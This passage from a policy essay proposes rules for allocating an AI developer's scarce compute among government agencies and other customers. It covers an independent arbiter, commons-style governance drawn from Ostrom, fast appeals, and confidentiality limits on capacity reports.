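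Under a duty of that kind, Anthropic could not favour a large bank over a small one without publishing a reason, and the government could move ahead of other users only through a published priority class. Some selection of users would still be necessary for a model that can hack into hospitals, so the duty would have to allow security conditions that are the same for everyone.

The developer is probably the right party to run the queue day to day, because it knows which jobs can wait. An agency that wants other customers excluded, such as the Department of Defense, should have to prove its case to someone else. The Commerce Department would be a poor judge because it manages compulsory rated orders and in June decided which organisations could use Mythos 5. A small independent body with access to the capacity reports would have less at stake.

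The economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had shared successfully for generations. Garrido-Merchán lists the features Ostrom found in them, including monitors who answer to the users, penalties that grow with the offence, and quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. Under a similar system for compute, hospitals and utilities would help the agencies write the priority rules. An agency that repeatedly labelled routine work as urgent would first get a warning and then lose some of its priority.

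Speed matters most in an appeal. Access to Mythos widened less than five weeks after the White House's opposition became public, so an ordinary lawsuit would have ended long after the dispute did. An excluded organisation could instead get written reasons and a decision from the independent body within a few days. Any restriction could lapse after two weeks unless the agency proved that the shortage continued. A court could review the case later, mainly to set limits for future cases.

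Export law offers much less protection. Sastry and colleagues recommend public comment on new rules, protection for whistle-blowers, and judicial review. The Commerce Department issued its January and November rules without prior public comment, as allowed by the export statute, which also exempts such decisions from the usual law on judicial review. A priority scheme built on export controls would have the same gaps.

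### Keeping reports from becoming control over customers

A government that knows who a developer's customers are can press the developer to drop some of them. In June, Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 only to organisations on a list that the Commerce Secretary could change at any time. A reporting duty could lead to similar control without any new order if officials routinely asked why a particular customer was using so much compute.

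The simplest protection is to leave out customers' names. The body can find a shortage from total use by broad groups, such as government, critical infrastructure, other customers and the developer's research, without knowing whether a particular newspaper or opposition party has an account. If one customer makes up most of a group, the body would have to merge that group with another before passing on any figures.

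The body can also pass on less information than it collects. Sastry and colleagues suggest technology that would show a regulator only whether a company complies with a rule, perhaps as a single yes or no. The body could likewise tell the NSA that other customers had delayed the agency's requests on three days in April, without revealing who those customers were or how many machines Anthropic had.

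US statistical law is a useful model. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act lets agencies use data they collected under a promise of confidentiality only for statistics, and an official who discloses the data can go to prison. The restriction would have to be slightly looser here, since the body must be able to rule on a particular shortage. Congress could permit that one use and forbid officials from using the reports to approve customers, award contracts or start unrelated investigations.

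The ban on using reported data in contract negotiations matters because the government is also a buyer. If the NSA's negotiators knew that a third of Anthropic's machines stood idle at night, they could press for a lower price. Anthropic would then have good reason to resist reporting, or to run unimportant work on the idle machines before each report was due.
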